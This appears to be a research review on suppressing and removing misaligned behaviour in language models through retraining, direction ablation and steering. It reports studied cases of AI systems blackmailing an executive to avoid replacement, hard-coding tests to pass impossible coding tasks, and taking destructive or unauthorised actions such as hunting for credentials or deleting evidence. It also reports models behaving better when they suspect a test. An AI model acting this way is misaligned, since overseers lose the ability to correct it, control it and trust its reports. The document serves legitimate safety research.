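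If harmful behavior follows the same pattern, a short round of safety training will hide it long before the network loses the representations that support it. But a model may keep those representations without keeping the drive. For example, it needs some representation of deception to recognize a lie in a text, even if it never lies.

### Removing a cheating habit by further training

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether behavior removed by training stays removed. The researchers made one model organism cheat on multiple-choice questions by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples. Most of these contained a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it. In the example responses, the reasoning mentioned the cue partway through and ended with the wrong answer. They made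 a second organism broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done.

The researchers measured cheating by asking each question with and without the cue, then calculating how often a correct answer changed to the planted wrong answer when the cue was present. This rate was 70.3% for the organism built from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

He and colleagues compared several ways of removing the habit. Supervised fine-tuning gave the organism 1,000 new questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. Gradient ascent trained it to make its old cheating responses less likely, while other examples preserved its normal answers. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO sampled four responses to each question, with a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one. It then strengthened or weakened each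 response according to

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If all four responses get the same reward, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. This can happen when the model always cheats or when it has nearly stopped. In the second case, GRPO rarely trains the model on what to do once it has begun to cheat.

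The paper's method, PEARL, fills that gap. It collects cheating responses from the organism, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there. It rewards continuations that recover and reach the correct answer, and trains only on the part the model adds. Some attempts still start from the question alone, as in GRPO.

On GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning cut cheating from 70.3% to 5.9%, GRPO cut it to 6.6%, and PEARL cut it to 2.0%. Gradient ascent cut it only to 44.7%. Before the model was taught to cheat, it had followed the planted cue 26.1% of the time, so the first three methods also taught it to resist cues that had misled it even before that.

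The cheating rate alone doesn't show whether a method removed cheating without damaging the model. Gradient ascent on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, cut cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, but accuracy on the same questions with cues fell to 0.7%. Random guessing would have scored at least 10%, since no question had more than ten options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers when a cue was present. Accuracy without cues fell only from 46.8% to 39.5%, so most of the damage was limited to questions with the cues that used to trigger cheating. PEARL reduced cheating to 1.6% on the same model and kept accuracy on cued questions at 48.1%.

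### How long the removal lasts

He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method of removal | Right after removal | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
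| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

With only 500 cheating examples, the rates rose much less, to between 5.8% and 9.4%. The unrelated examples roughly doubled the cheating rate under all three methods, even though they never rewarded cheating. Ordinary updates to a model can therefore weaken a removal unintentionally.

PEARL wasn't always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning after 500 cheating examples, but supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He et al. suggest that supervised examples work well when they directly target a narrow cue.

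Unrelated training can also remove a habit. GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving its cheating rate at 74.8%, but training on reasoning examples that did not target cheating lowered the rate to 5.2%. The same training raised the model's accuracy without cues from 25.1% to 50.8%. Learning to reason through questions seems to have replaced the habit of copying the cue.

The broadly misaligned organism had no cue to target, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety examples. Before the removal, the organism gave misaligned responses 29.5% of the time. The next table shows the rates after the removal and after further training on insecure code. It also includes the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had no misalignment training before the safety examples. In this experiment, GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

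| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The corrected models became misaligned more slowly than the original. If the old misalignment were dormant, we might expect them to do so faster, but the safety examples could have masked this effect by making any new misalignment harder to learn. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the original model the same safety training before training it on insecure code.

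A low rate of misalignment right after removal doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low. On 48 other questions, supervised training on recoveries from cut-off misaligned responses reduced misalignment to 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for PEARL. After further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate was 12.5% with the supervised method and 2.0% with PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning examples, which had partly restored cheating, did not restore the broad misalignment.

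PEARL samples up to three times as many responses as GRPO, an advantage that isn't part of its design. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of responses, its misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for a matching version of PEARL. The same language model rewarded PEARL's responses and judged the results, but the rates stayed low when other models judged them.

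### Removing a persona's direction

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares removing a direction for a misaligned persona from Qwen2.5 models during a run with intervening during training.

A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned responses to about 21% of general questions. Deleting its persona direction during a run, in the most effective group of layers, cut this to about 10%, while deleting a random direction left it near 22%. The proportion of coherent responses was about the same in both cases, so the drop wasn't due to gibberish. Deleting the persona direction in every layer cut misalignment to 3.1% but also reduced coherence.

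The direction therefore contributed to the misalignment, but half of the misaligned responses remained after it was removed from those layers. Removing a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not have the same effect, although the two directions partly overlap.

In the training experiment, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on the same kind of medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave misalignment of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction.

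The proposed explanation is that training compensated for the subtraction. Suppose the bad medical advice is easiest to reproduce when the activations extend 3 units along the persona direction. If the intervention subtracts 4 units throughout training, training has to adjust the weights to produce 7 units so that 3 remain. Once the subtraction stops, the activations extend 7 units along the persona direction instead of 3.

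According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues used the opposite intervention in 2025 to prevent a trait. They added the trait's direction during training, so the weights learned to produce less of it. In the example, adding 3 units would leave none for the weights to produce.

### When removal during training helps

In another experiment, deleting the persona direction during training reduced misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Without any intervention, 4.75% of the model's responses were misaligned. When they deleted the persona direction throughout training and then tested the model without the deletion, the rate was 1.6%. Deleting a random direction instead gave a rate of 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code. The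 result comes from a single training run.

Casademunt and colleagues had already obtained a larger effect in 2025. Drake and Eberstadt report that Casademunt's team deleted directions while fine-tuning models on insecure code, then tested the models with the deletion turned off. Misalignment fell about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

Drake and Eberstadt explain these successes by treating the persona as a shortcut. Insecure code never openly expresses harmful intent, and a small LoRA addition has little capacity to learn to write such code as a separate skill. Strengthening a persona the model already has reduces the training error easily, but it also makes the model misaligned elsewhere. If researchers block this shortcut, the model has to learn the narrow skill instead.

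In their results, misalignment fell as the capacity for change rose, which fits this account. The rank of a LoRA addition limits how many independent changes it can make. At rank 1, 10.4% of responses were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% when all the weights were trained on the same code. Moving the activations toward the persona also reduced the original model's error on insecure code, but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning had built the narrow skill. However, the same shift reduced the error on secure code by about 70% as much as on insecure code, so most of the benefit can't have come from a link between the persona and insecurity.

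On this account, bad medical advice is different because it is already close to broad misalignment. Training a model on it produces misalignment even when all the weights can change, and the persona is part of a solution spread across many of those changes. Working against the persona then causes training to strengthen it.

This account may be right, but the two experiments differ in more than their training data. The experiment that backfired used a smaller model, trained all its weights and subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, while the one that helped used a larger model, trained only a small set of added weights and deleted everything along the direction. Casademunt and colleagues also used deletion.

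The invented example suggests that the type of edit matters. A model can offset a fixed subtraction of 4 by producing 4 more. If the edit instead sets the activation along the direction to zero, producing more has no effect at that point, so there is no comparable pressure during training to strengthen the persona. Drake and Eberstadt could test this by zeroing the activation, rather than subtracting from it, while training the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. If misalignment still rose, that would support their explanation over this one.

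### Misalignment that returns through other features

There is some evidence that blocking can work even when the training data is openly harmful. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while restricting 20 internal features, which are directions that an automated method had picked out of the activations. They chose features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty during training was proportional to

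max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activation in the model under training and z₀ is its activation in the original model. If z₀ is 2, an activation of 5 gives a penalty of 9, and an activation of 2 or less gives none. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applied to activations below z₀ instead. Unlike a fixed subtraction, this penalty does not push the model to overshoot.

Without the penalty, 40% of responses to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but left 12% of responses incoherent. Penalizing the same features also reduced misalignment with other kinds of training data. Averaged over six kinds, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by less than 3 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on.

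These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Drake and Eberstadt also trained for only one pass, so the behavior they removed might also have returned with longer training.

The signal behind the returning misalignment was already present at layer 20, in a form that the penalty there didn't cover. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, which the penalty did not restrict, and the misalignment still came back. They then replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model while generating each word, and this eliminated the misalignment.

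A new search found other features at that layer that could also control misalignment. Training had produced the same behavior through features that had not been penalized. This resembles the planner choosing the misleading plan that its detector missed, except that here the model did no reasoning. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the old and new features together, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training.

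## What happens when the removed drive was a restraint

Removing a drive can also bring out behavior that was rare or absent before, if that drive was restraining another one. Refusal is the most familiar example. A chat model that loses it answers harmful requests it would otherwise turn down. A restraint opposes a different drive, unlike a counterweight, which opposes a signal and offsets the loss when that signal is removed.

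### How a release differs from a takeover

Suppose a model finds a mistake in its own work and can either report it or hide it. A caution drive adds 3 to the score for reporting and subtracts 2 from the score for hiding, and the rest of the network adds 1 to each. The totals are 4 and −1, so the model hides the mistake 0.7% of the time.

Removing caution cuts the score for reporting to 1 and raises the score for hiding from −1 to 1, so the model hides the mistake 50% of the time. A researcher who knows only that caution favors reporting would expect the score for hiding to stay at −1, and would therefore predict that the model hides the mistake 12% of the time.

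The gap between 12% and 50% is the release, the same effect that raised the odds of pear to plum from 2.7 to 20.1 at the earlier junction. Measuring it requires knowing how strong the other drive was in the intact network, which the main experiments on language models don't provide. They compare rates of misbehavior before and after an edit, and either an ordinary takeover or a release could raise that rate.

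These experiments also steer the model instead of deleting a direction, so their edits can overshoot.

### Emotion directions that change choices

Some emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may act as restraints. Sofroniew and colleagues made directions for 171 emotion words, which respond to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. As the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking increases, activity rises along the "afraid" direction and falls along the "calm" direction.

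The directions also affect what the model chooses, so they can work as drives whether or not the model feels anything. The researchers asked it to pick between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being picked would rise to 77% with "blissful" and fall to 15% with "hostile".

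### Blackmail with less nervousness

In one safety test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a set of such scenarios on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, though the released model rarely does. Activity along the "desperate" direction spiked as the model reasoned about how little time it had and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when it went back to routine emails.

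The researchers then steered the model along several emotion directions.

| Direction | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Added | More blackmail |
| Calm | Added | Less blackmail |
| Anger | Added moderately | More blackmail |
| Anger | Added strongly | The model exposes the affair to the whole company |
| Calm | Subtracted | Extreme responses, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Nervous | Subtracted | More blackmail |

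Secondary accounts of the study report a blackmail rate of 72% when desperation was added and zero when calm was added. Both figures come from strengthening a signal. Only the last two rows of the table involve weakening one, so only they resemble removals.

The nervousness result is the better candidate for a case where the edit released a restrained drive. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model had been hesitating and that the edit emboldened it. If so, the drive toward blackmail was already there, and nervousness had been restraining it.

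Subtracting calm is harder to interpret because it may amount to adding desperation. The "calm" direction lowers the logits of words such as "desperate", so subtracting it raises them. If the two directions had length one and a dot product of −0.5, for example, subtracting 2 units of calm would add 1 unit of desperation. Subtracting nervousness has a milder version of this problem, since its direction lowers the logits of "celebrating" and "proud". Deleting each direction, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, would avoid removing more of it than was there.

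The edits may also change how the model perceives other people. The "desperate" direction was active while the model read the executive pleading with a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, before it became active for Alex. Subtracting nervousness throughout a run could therefore make the executive seem less nervous to the model, which might change its judgment of whether a threat would work.

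Strong anger led the model to tell everyone about the affair instead of using it for blackmail, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail could mistake this for an improvement. The same mistake is possible after a drive is removed, if the removal releases a behavior the researcher isn't studying.

*Gemotions*, a replication on the open-weight model Gemma4-31B, found effects in the same direction but much smaller. The unedited model blackmailed in 86% of runs. The rate was 91% with calm subtracted, 89% with desperation added and 82% with calm added. Because the high starting rate leaves little room for an increase, comparing odds is fairer. Going from 86% to 91% multiplies the odds of blackmail by about 1.65, which would raise a starting rate of 22% to 32%, still far below 72%. Reliably distinguishing 91% from 86% takes more than 600 runs per condition.

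### Cheating on impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the model coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, the model had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the tests used lists with a shared mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for every list. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

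Adding calm reduced this kind of cheating, while subtracting it led to cheating with outbursts in the text such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a reader could have missed the desperation. If removing a restraint releases a drive that doesn't show in the text, checking the model's tone won't reveal it.

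### Flattery and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions also affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. If warmth toward the user also restrains harshness, removing sycophancy should make a model rude.

Anthropic's safety report for Sonnet 4.5, the *System Card* (2025), has some evidence of such a trade-off. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the logits of an earlier version and the final one to make the effects of training easier to see. The exaggerated model was much blunter and sometimes answered a user's factual error with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and warns that pushing such training too far might make models rude.

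Ordinary training can produce a mild version of the same effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

Both results can be explained without assuming that removing one drive released another. Flattery and harshness may be opposite ends of one direction, in which case moving a model away from flattery moves it toward harshness. If they are separate drives, a researcher should be able to reduce both at once.

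### Moods that make a model stop and think

In Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, positive moods made misbehavior more likely. Anthropic studied destructive actions during coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut off real internal sessions just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue them.

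Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In unedited sessions, activity along positive emotions was also higher before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think, while activity along negative emotions and careful traits was lower.

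In these sessions, deliberation seems to act as the restraint, and a good mood weakens it. This could also explain the blackmail result, since the earlier model may have been less likely to stop and reconsider without its nervousness. However, Anthropic's figures for destructive actions compare adding each direction with subtracting it, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the subtraction.

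Calm reduced blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, but the similar emotions "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview. The two studies used different models, but they also tested different situations. Alex faces a threat and a deadline, and desperation leads to blackmail. In a coding session, the main danger is that the model acts too hastily, and worry slows it down. A direction may therefore restrain one drive and strengthen another, so a developer who removes it after testing a single situation could make the model less safe in other situations.

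Some features represent both a bad action and a warning against it. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched the computer's memory for them. Anthropic steered it along a feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature stopped the search, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider searching memory. Adding a moderate amount of the feature also stopped the search, but the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to do it.

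In other settings, adding a little of such a feature made misbehavior more common, and adding more made it less common. Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal brings the bad action to mind, while a strong one also triggers guilt or refusal. Removing the feature doesn't release misbehavior, because it removes the temptation along with the warning.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

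Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that someone is testing it. If that representation restrains bad behavior, the model will behave worse in ordinary use than in its safety tests. Researchers can check for this by suppressing the representation during a test.

Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5 with 14 directions. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the Assistant as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as an AI having a conversation. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every position in the text.

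The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a reason to misbehave and an apparent chance to get away with it. More than 80% of the time, the unedited model wrote that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. All 14 subtractions made such remarks less common, and some also led to misbehavior. The misbehavior rate was either zero or between 1% and 5% for most subtractions, and 8–9% at most. Subtracting ten random features of the same size reduced the remarks less and never led to misbehavior. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any edit.

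In one scenario, the model has been leaking a company's techniques to students, and an upcoming compliance scan could expose it. A maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unedited model refused emphatically. After the testing-versus-conversation direction was subtracted, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unedited model hadn't mentioned a test, so if awareness of being tested was restraining it, that wasn't visible in its written answer.

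A small change in scores could produce such a reversal. The model always output its top-scoring next word in this experiment, so a bad action that scored a close second would never have appeared in the unedited model's results.

After the edit, misbehavior rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios that tempted the model to sabotage research, which is only one or a few cases. It stayed at zero in another test, about financial crimes. The unedited model had said it might be in a test in only 10% of the financial scenarios, so there may have been less awareness to suppress.

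An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to having directions subtracted. With some of them removed, it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but the model also improved in ways that didn't depend on it.

### What the model does instead

Longer tests give a better idea of which behavior takes over. Another model, acting as an auditor, built 50 scenarios for Sonnet 4.5, some with many steps. Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fiction-versus-reality direction increased several kinds of concerning behavior more than subtracting random features did.

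In one scenario, the model manages mining equipment and learns that toxic runoff is reaching three villages. The unedited model said it appeared to be in a test and refused to take part. With "fake or suspicious content" subtracted, the model kept maximizing production even after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

Most of the increase came from the model complying with harmful instructions and going along with the scenarios it was given. Anthropic did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own unprompted. The edited model was still doing what seemed to be expected in its situation, so the drive now governing its behavior was probably its ordinary tendency to complete the task. Training normally rewards that tendency, but here it is harmful because nothing restrains it.

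### The same edit in later models

Anthropic changed the training of Claude Opus 4.5 to reduce evaluation awareness, partly by leaving out scenarios that resembled honeypots. It then repeated the experiment on that model and several later ones.

| Model | What rose | What changed little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Misbehavior in honeypots, research sabotage, compliance with harmful instructions | Financial crimes |
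| Opus 4.5 | Misaligned behavior in audits and blackmail, both slightly | Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime |
| Opus 4.6 | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing, sycophancy |
| Mythos Preview | Cooperation with misuse, and to a smaller extent with harmful system prompts | Power-seeking, self-preservation |

In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that only the testing-versus-conversation direction had a clear effect. Subtracting it made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives a model before users talk to it). Deception, self-preservation and power-seeking also increased, but by less.

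In Mythos Preview, the largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose slightly, but Anthropic notes that no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Anthropic later reported a somewhat larger but still modest effect on deception and important omissions in Claude Opus 4.7.

The behavior that follows removal is somewhat consistent across these results. When their awareness of being tested was suppressed, the models mostly became easier to misuse. If good behavior in tests had been hiding a drive for power or survival, the suppression should have brought out that drive most strongly.

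The absence of blackmail in Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit didn't remove all of the model's awareness of being tested. After the edit, the model almost never wrote about being in a test. But when Anthropic checked 50 random points in each response with a tool that translates activations into text, it still often found signs of unspoken awareness. The remaining awareness could still have restrained blackmail.

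Effect sizes aren't comparable across models. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic subtracted a quarter of the average activation size at one middle layer. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it subtracted a smaller amount at every layer. Each time, it used roughly the largest edit that didn't garble the output. A weaker effect in one model might mean either that awareness mattered less or that the edit removed less of it.

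The question is more pressing for newer models. Sonnet 5's outputs mention being in a test much more often than those of earlier models, and Anthropic reports that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behavior have so far been modest. Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, also shows significant awareness of being tested, which Anthropic says isn't always expressed in words.

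### Whether any disturbance would do the same

Subtracting any large direction might make a model behave worse by disrupting its reasoning. The edited Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas unedited models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests the edit may have weakened the model's reasoning, or put it into a mode where it took every natural action available without considering the ethics.

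In the honeypot tests, subtracting ten random features as controls produced no misbehavior, which counts against this explanation. The evidence for it is stronger in Opus 4.5, where subtracting random features also increased misaligned behavior, though less than subtracting the awareness directions did. Anthropic concludes that the disturbance itself caused some of this effect, but probably not all of it. On tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness directions did, and some awareness directions made the model behave better.

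For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the controls came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. The controls had much smaller effects than the strongest awareness direction, so general disturbance can't explain all of the results. But it makes the small increases hard to interpret.

### Whether the edit also removed ethical caution

A direction meant to capture evaluation awareness might also capture something else. Suppose a model's activations are two numbers, (4, 2), where the first measures awareness and the second measures ethical caution. If a researcher's direction is an equal mixture of the two, deleting it subtracts 3 from each number and leaves (1, −1). The model still has some awareness, but its caution has changed sign. Its misbehavior would then show what happens without caution, and would be weak evidence about whether it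 behaves well only in tests.

Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considers it less likely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behavior and the features don't appear to encode ethics. The argument is weaker for the features, since one is labeled "lessons or tests from fate or God", and a test from God is usually a moral one. The feature for unsafe code in Mythos Preview also shows that a single direction can combine a topic with disapproval of it.

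The result of one audit is consistent with a loss of caution. The model had to train a content filter and was given user data marked "do not use". With "fake or suspicious content" subtracted, the model used the data while stating that this violated the policy. It still recognized the rule, so the edit had changed how much the rule affected its decision. But the same result could occur if the model follows rules mainly when it suspects a test.

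Researchers reported in June 2026 that sycophancy directions also affect evaluation awareness. A developer who subtracts a sycophancy direction might therefore change how strongly the model represents being in a test, which could account for part of any improvement in its test scores.

To separate awareness from caution, a researcher could take the awareness direction, subtract the part that lies along a direction for caution, and repeat the experiment with the rest. If misbehavior no longer rose, the original effect probably came from the loss of caution.

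### Whether good behavior depended on a test

The remaining explanation is that the models behaved well partly because they represented the situation as a test. They need not have planned to deceive anyone, since, as Anthropic points out, recognizing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. Anthropic also suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. Suppressing its awareness of being tested would then stop it from noticing a suspicious request, much as the cheese edit may have stopped the mouse from perceiving the cheese.

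If a model recognizes misuse partly by suspecting a test, it may have the same suspicion when a real user attempts misuse, so its restraint would carry over to ordinary use. If only signs of an artificial scenario restrain it, it would lose that restraint when the signs are missing. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in audits, but in only about 0.3% of its turns during real coding work. The coding sessions mostly had lower stakes than the audits, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would interpret a real attempt at misuse.

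Evidence from unedited runs is weak but points toward some restraint. Anthropic took 1,000 responses that the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 gave to the honeypots and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Activity in four awareness features predicted slightly better than chance which of these responses would be misaligned, but it explained only a small part of the variation.

An experiment on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model, gave a different result. Suppressing evaluation awareness left the model's self-preservation scores nearly unchanged, while eliciting awareness lowered them from 56.7% to 39.9%, roughly halving the odds. Awareness can therefore restrain self-preservation in this model, but it apparently had little effect in the intact model.

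The mouse showed the same asymmetry with the top-right vector. Adding the vector redirected the mouse, but subtracting it did almost nothing. If the Nemotron model wasn't already representing a test, the edit had little to remove. Measuring the model's awareness of being tested before the edit would check this, since suppression should matter most in scenarios where that awareness was already high.

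## The personas a language model falls back on

When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in its models, the models mostly kept doing what the prompt asked, even when that was harmful. Chat models often keep behaving like assistants after losing a drive, although that behavior is also learned. To find out what else models fall back on, researchers have steered them away from the helpful assistant persona and, in other experiments, removed harmful personas.

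### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model, which has had only pre-training, continues whatever text it receives. It can serve as a rough assistant if that text looks like a conversation with one. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most likely continuation. Post-training adjusts the weights so that the model answers this way without the samples.

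The Assistant still shows traces of the characters in the pre-training text. In an answer about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, so the model probably drew it from such stories.

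There are two opposing views of what lies beneath the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine that only works out what the Assistant would probably do. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to further them. Removing the Assistant should bring out other characters if the first view is right, and the network's own aims if the second is.

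### Locating the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues tested their 275 roles on three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each role and had the models answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether the model had played the role fully, partly or not at all in each answer. Only answers in which it played the role counted toward the role's average activations.

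The researchers found that these averages varied most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator end, but it was well inside the range of the other roles along the next nine directions.

The Assistant Axis is a direction calculated more simply:

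axis = average for the default Assistant − average for all fully played roles

It lies close to the main direction of variation, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

### What appears when the Assistant recedes

Lu and colleagues then steered the models away from the Assistant while asking them about themselves. Each prompt assigned one of 50 roles similar to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger. Without steering, the models usually accepted the role but still identified as an AI. With moderate steering, they more often took on the role completely.

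When the researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, the unsteered model gave its real name and developer. The steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code".

| Model | Identities under moderate steering | Under extreme steering |
|---|---|---|
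| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman about equally | Mystical, theatrical voice |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman, rarely human | Mystical, theatrical voice |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human, with invented life histories | Often still human, sometimes mystical |

Llama was the most likely of the three models to stop acting as the Assistant. All three took on other characters rather than settling into a neutral state. This is consistent with the next strongest persona taking over, but the prompt strongly influenced which persona that was. For example, a model told to be a debugger has an obvious character to fall back on. Steering the same models without assigning a role would better show what they fall back on by themselves.

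The mystical voice may be a result of steering too far. If A is the Assistant's average and R is the average of the roles, subtracting the whole axis from the Assistant gives

A − (A − R) = R

Suppose the Assistant is at 10 along the axis, the average role is at 4 and a ghost is at −2. Subtracting 6 moves the model from the Assistant to the average role, and subtracting 12 moves it to the ghost. Deleting the signal would put the model at 0, between the average role and the ghost. The way the axis is calculated doesn't make any of these points represent the absence of a character, so there is no reason to expect steering or deletion to produce a neutral model.

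Distance from the Assistant also only partly predicts how the new character will behave. In another test, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role in the first exchange, then asked it a harmful question in the second. Models further from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

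### The axis before post-training

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which don't specify who is speaking.

Steering toward the Assistant end made both base models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and agreeable traits more often. They mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose much less often. The contrast between professional and spiritual speakers therefore existed before post-training, which may be why the chat models sound mystical when researchers steer them away from the Assistant end.

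These results suggest that post-training builds the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the base model could already play, and adds details such as being an AI. Marks and colleagues report that features found in base models usually still work in the chat versions, which also suggests that post-training reuses existing features. They warn that this evidence may be skewed, because reused features could be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates.

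### Keeping a model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for how far the activations h extend along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units to activations that extend only 2 units along the axis and leaves those that extend 8 units unchanged. The researchers set this minimum, τ, at about the Assistant's usual value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

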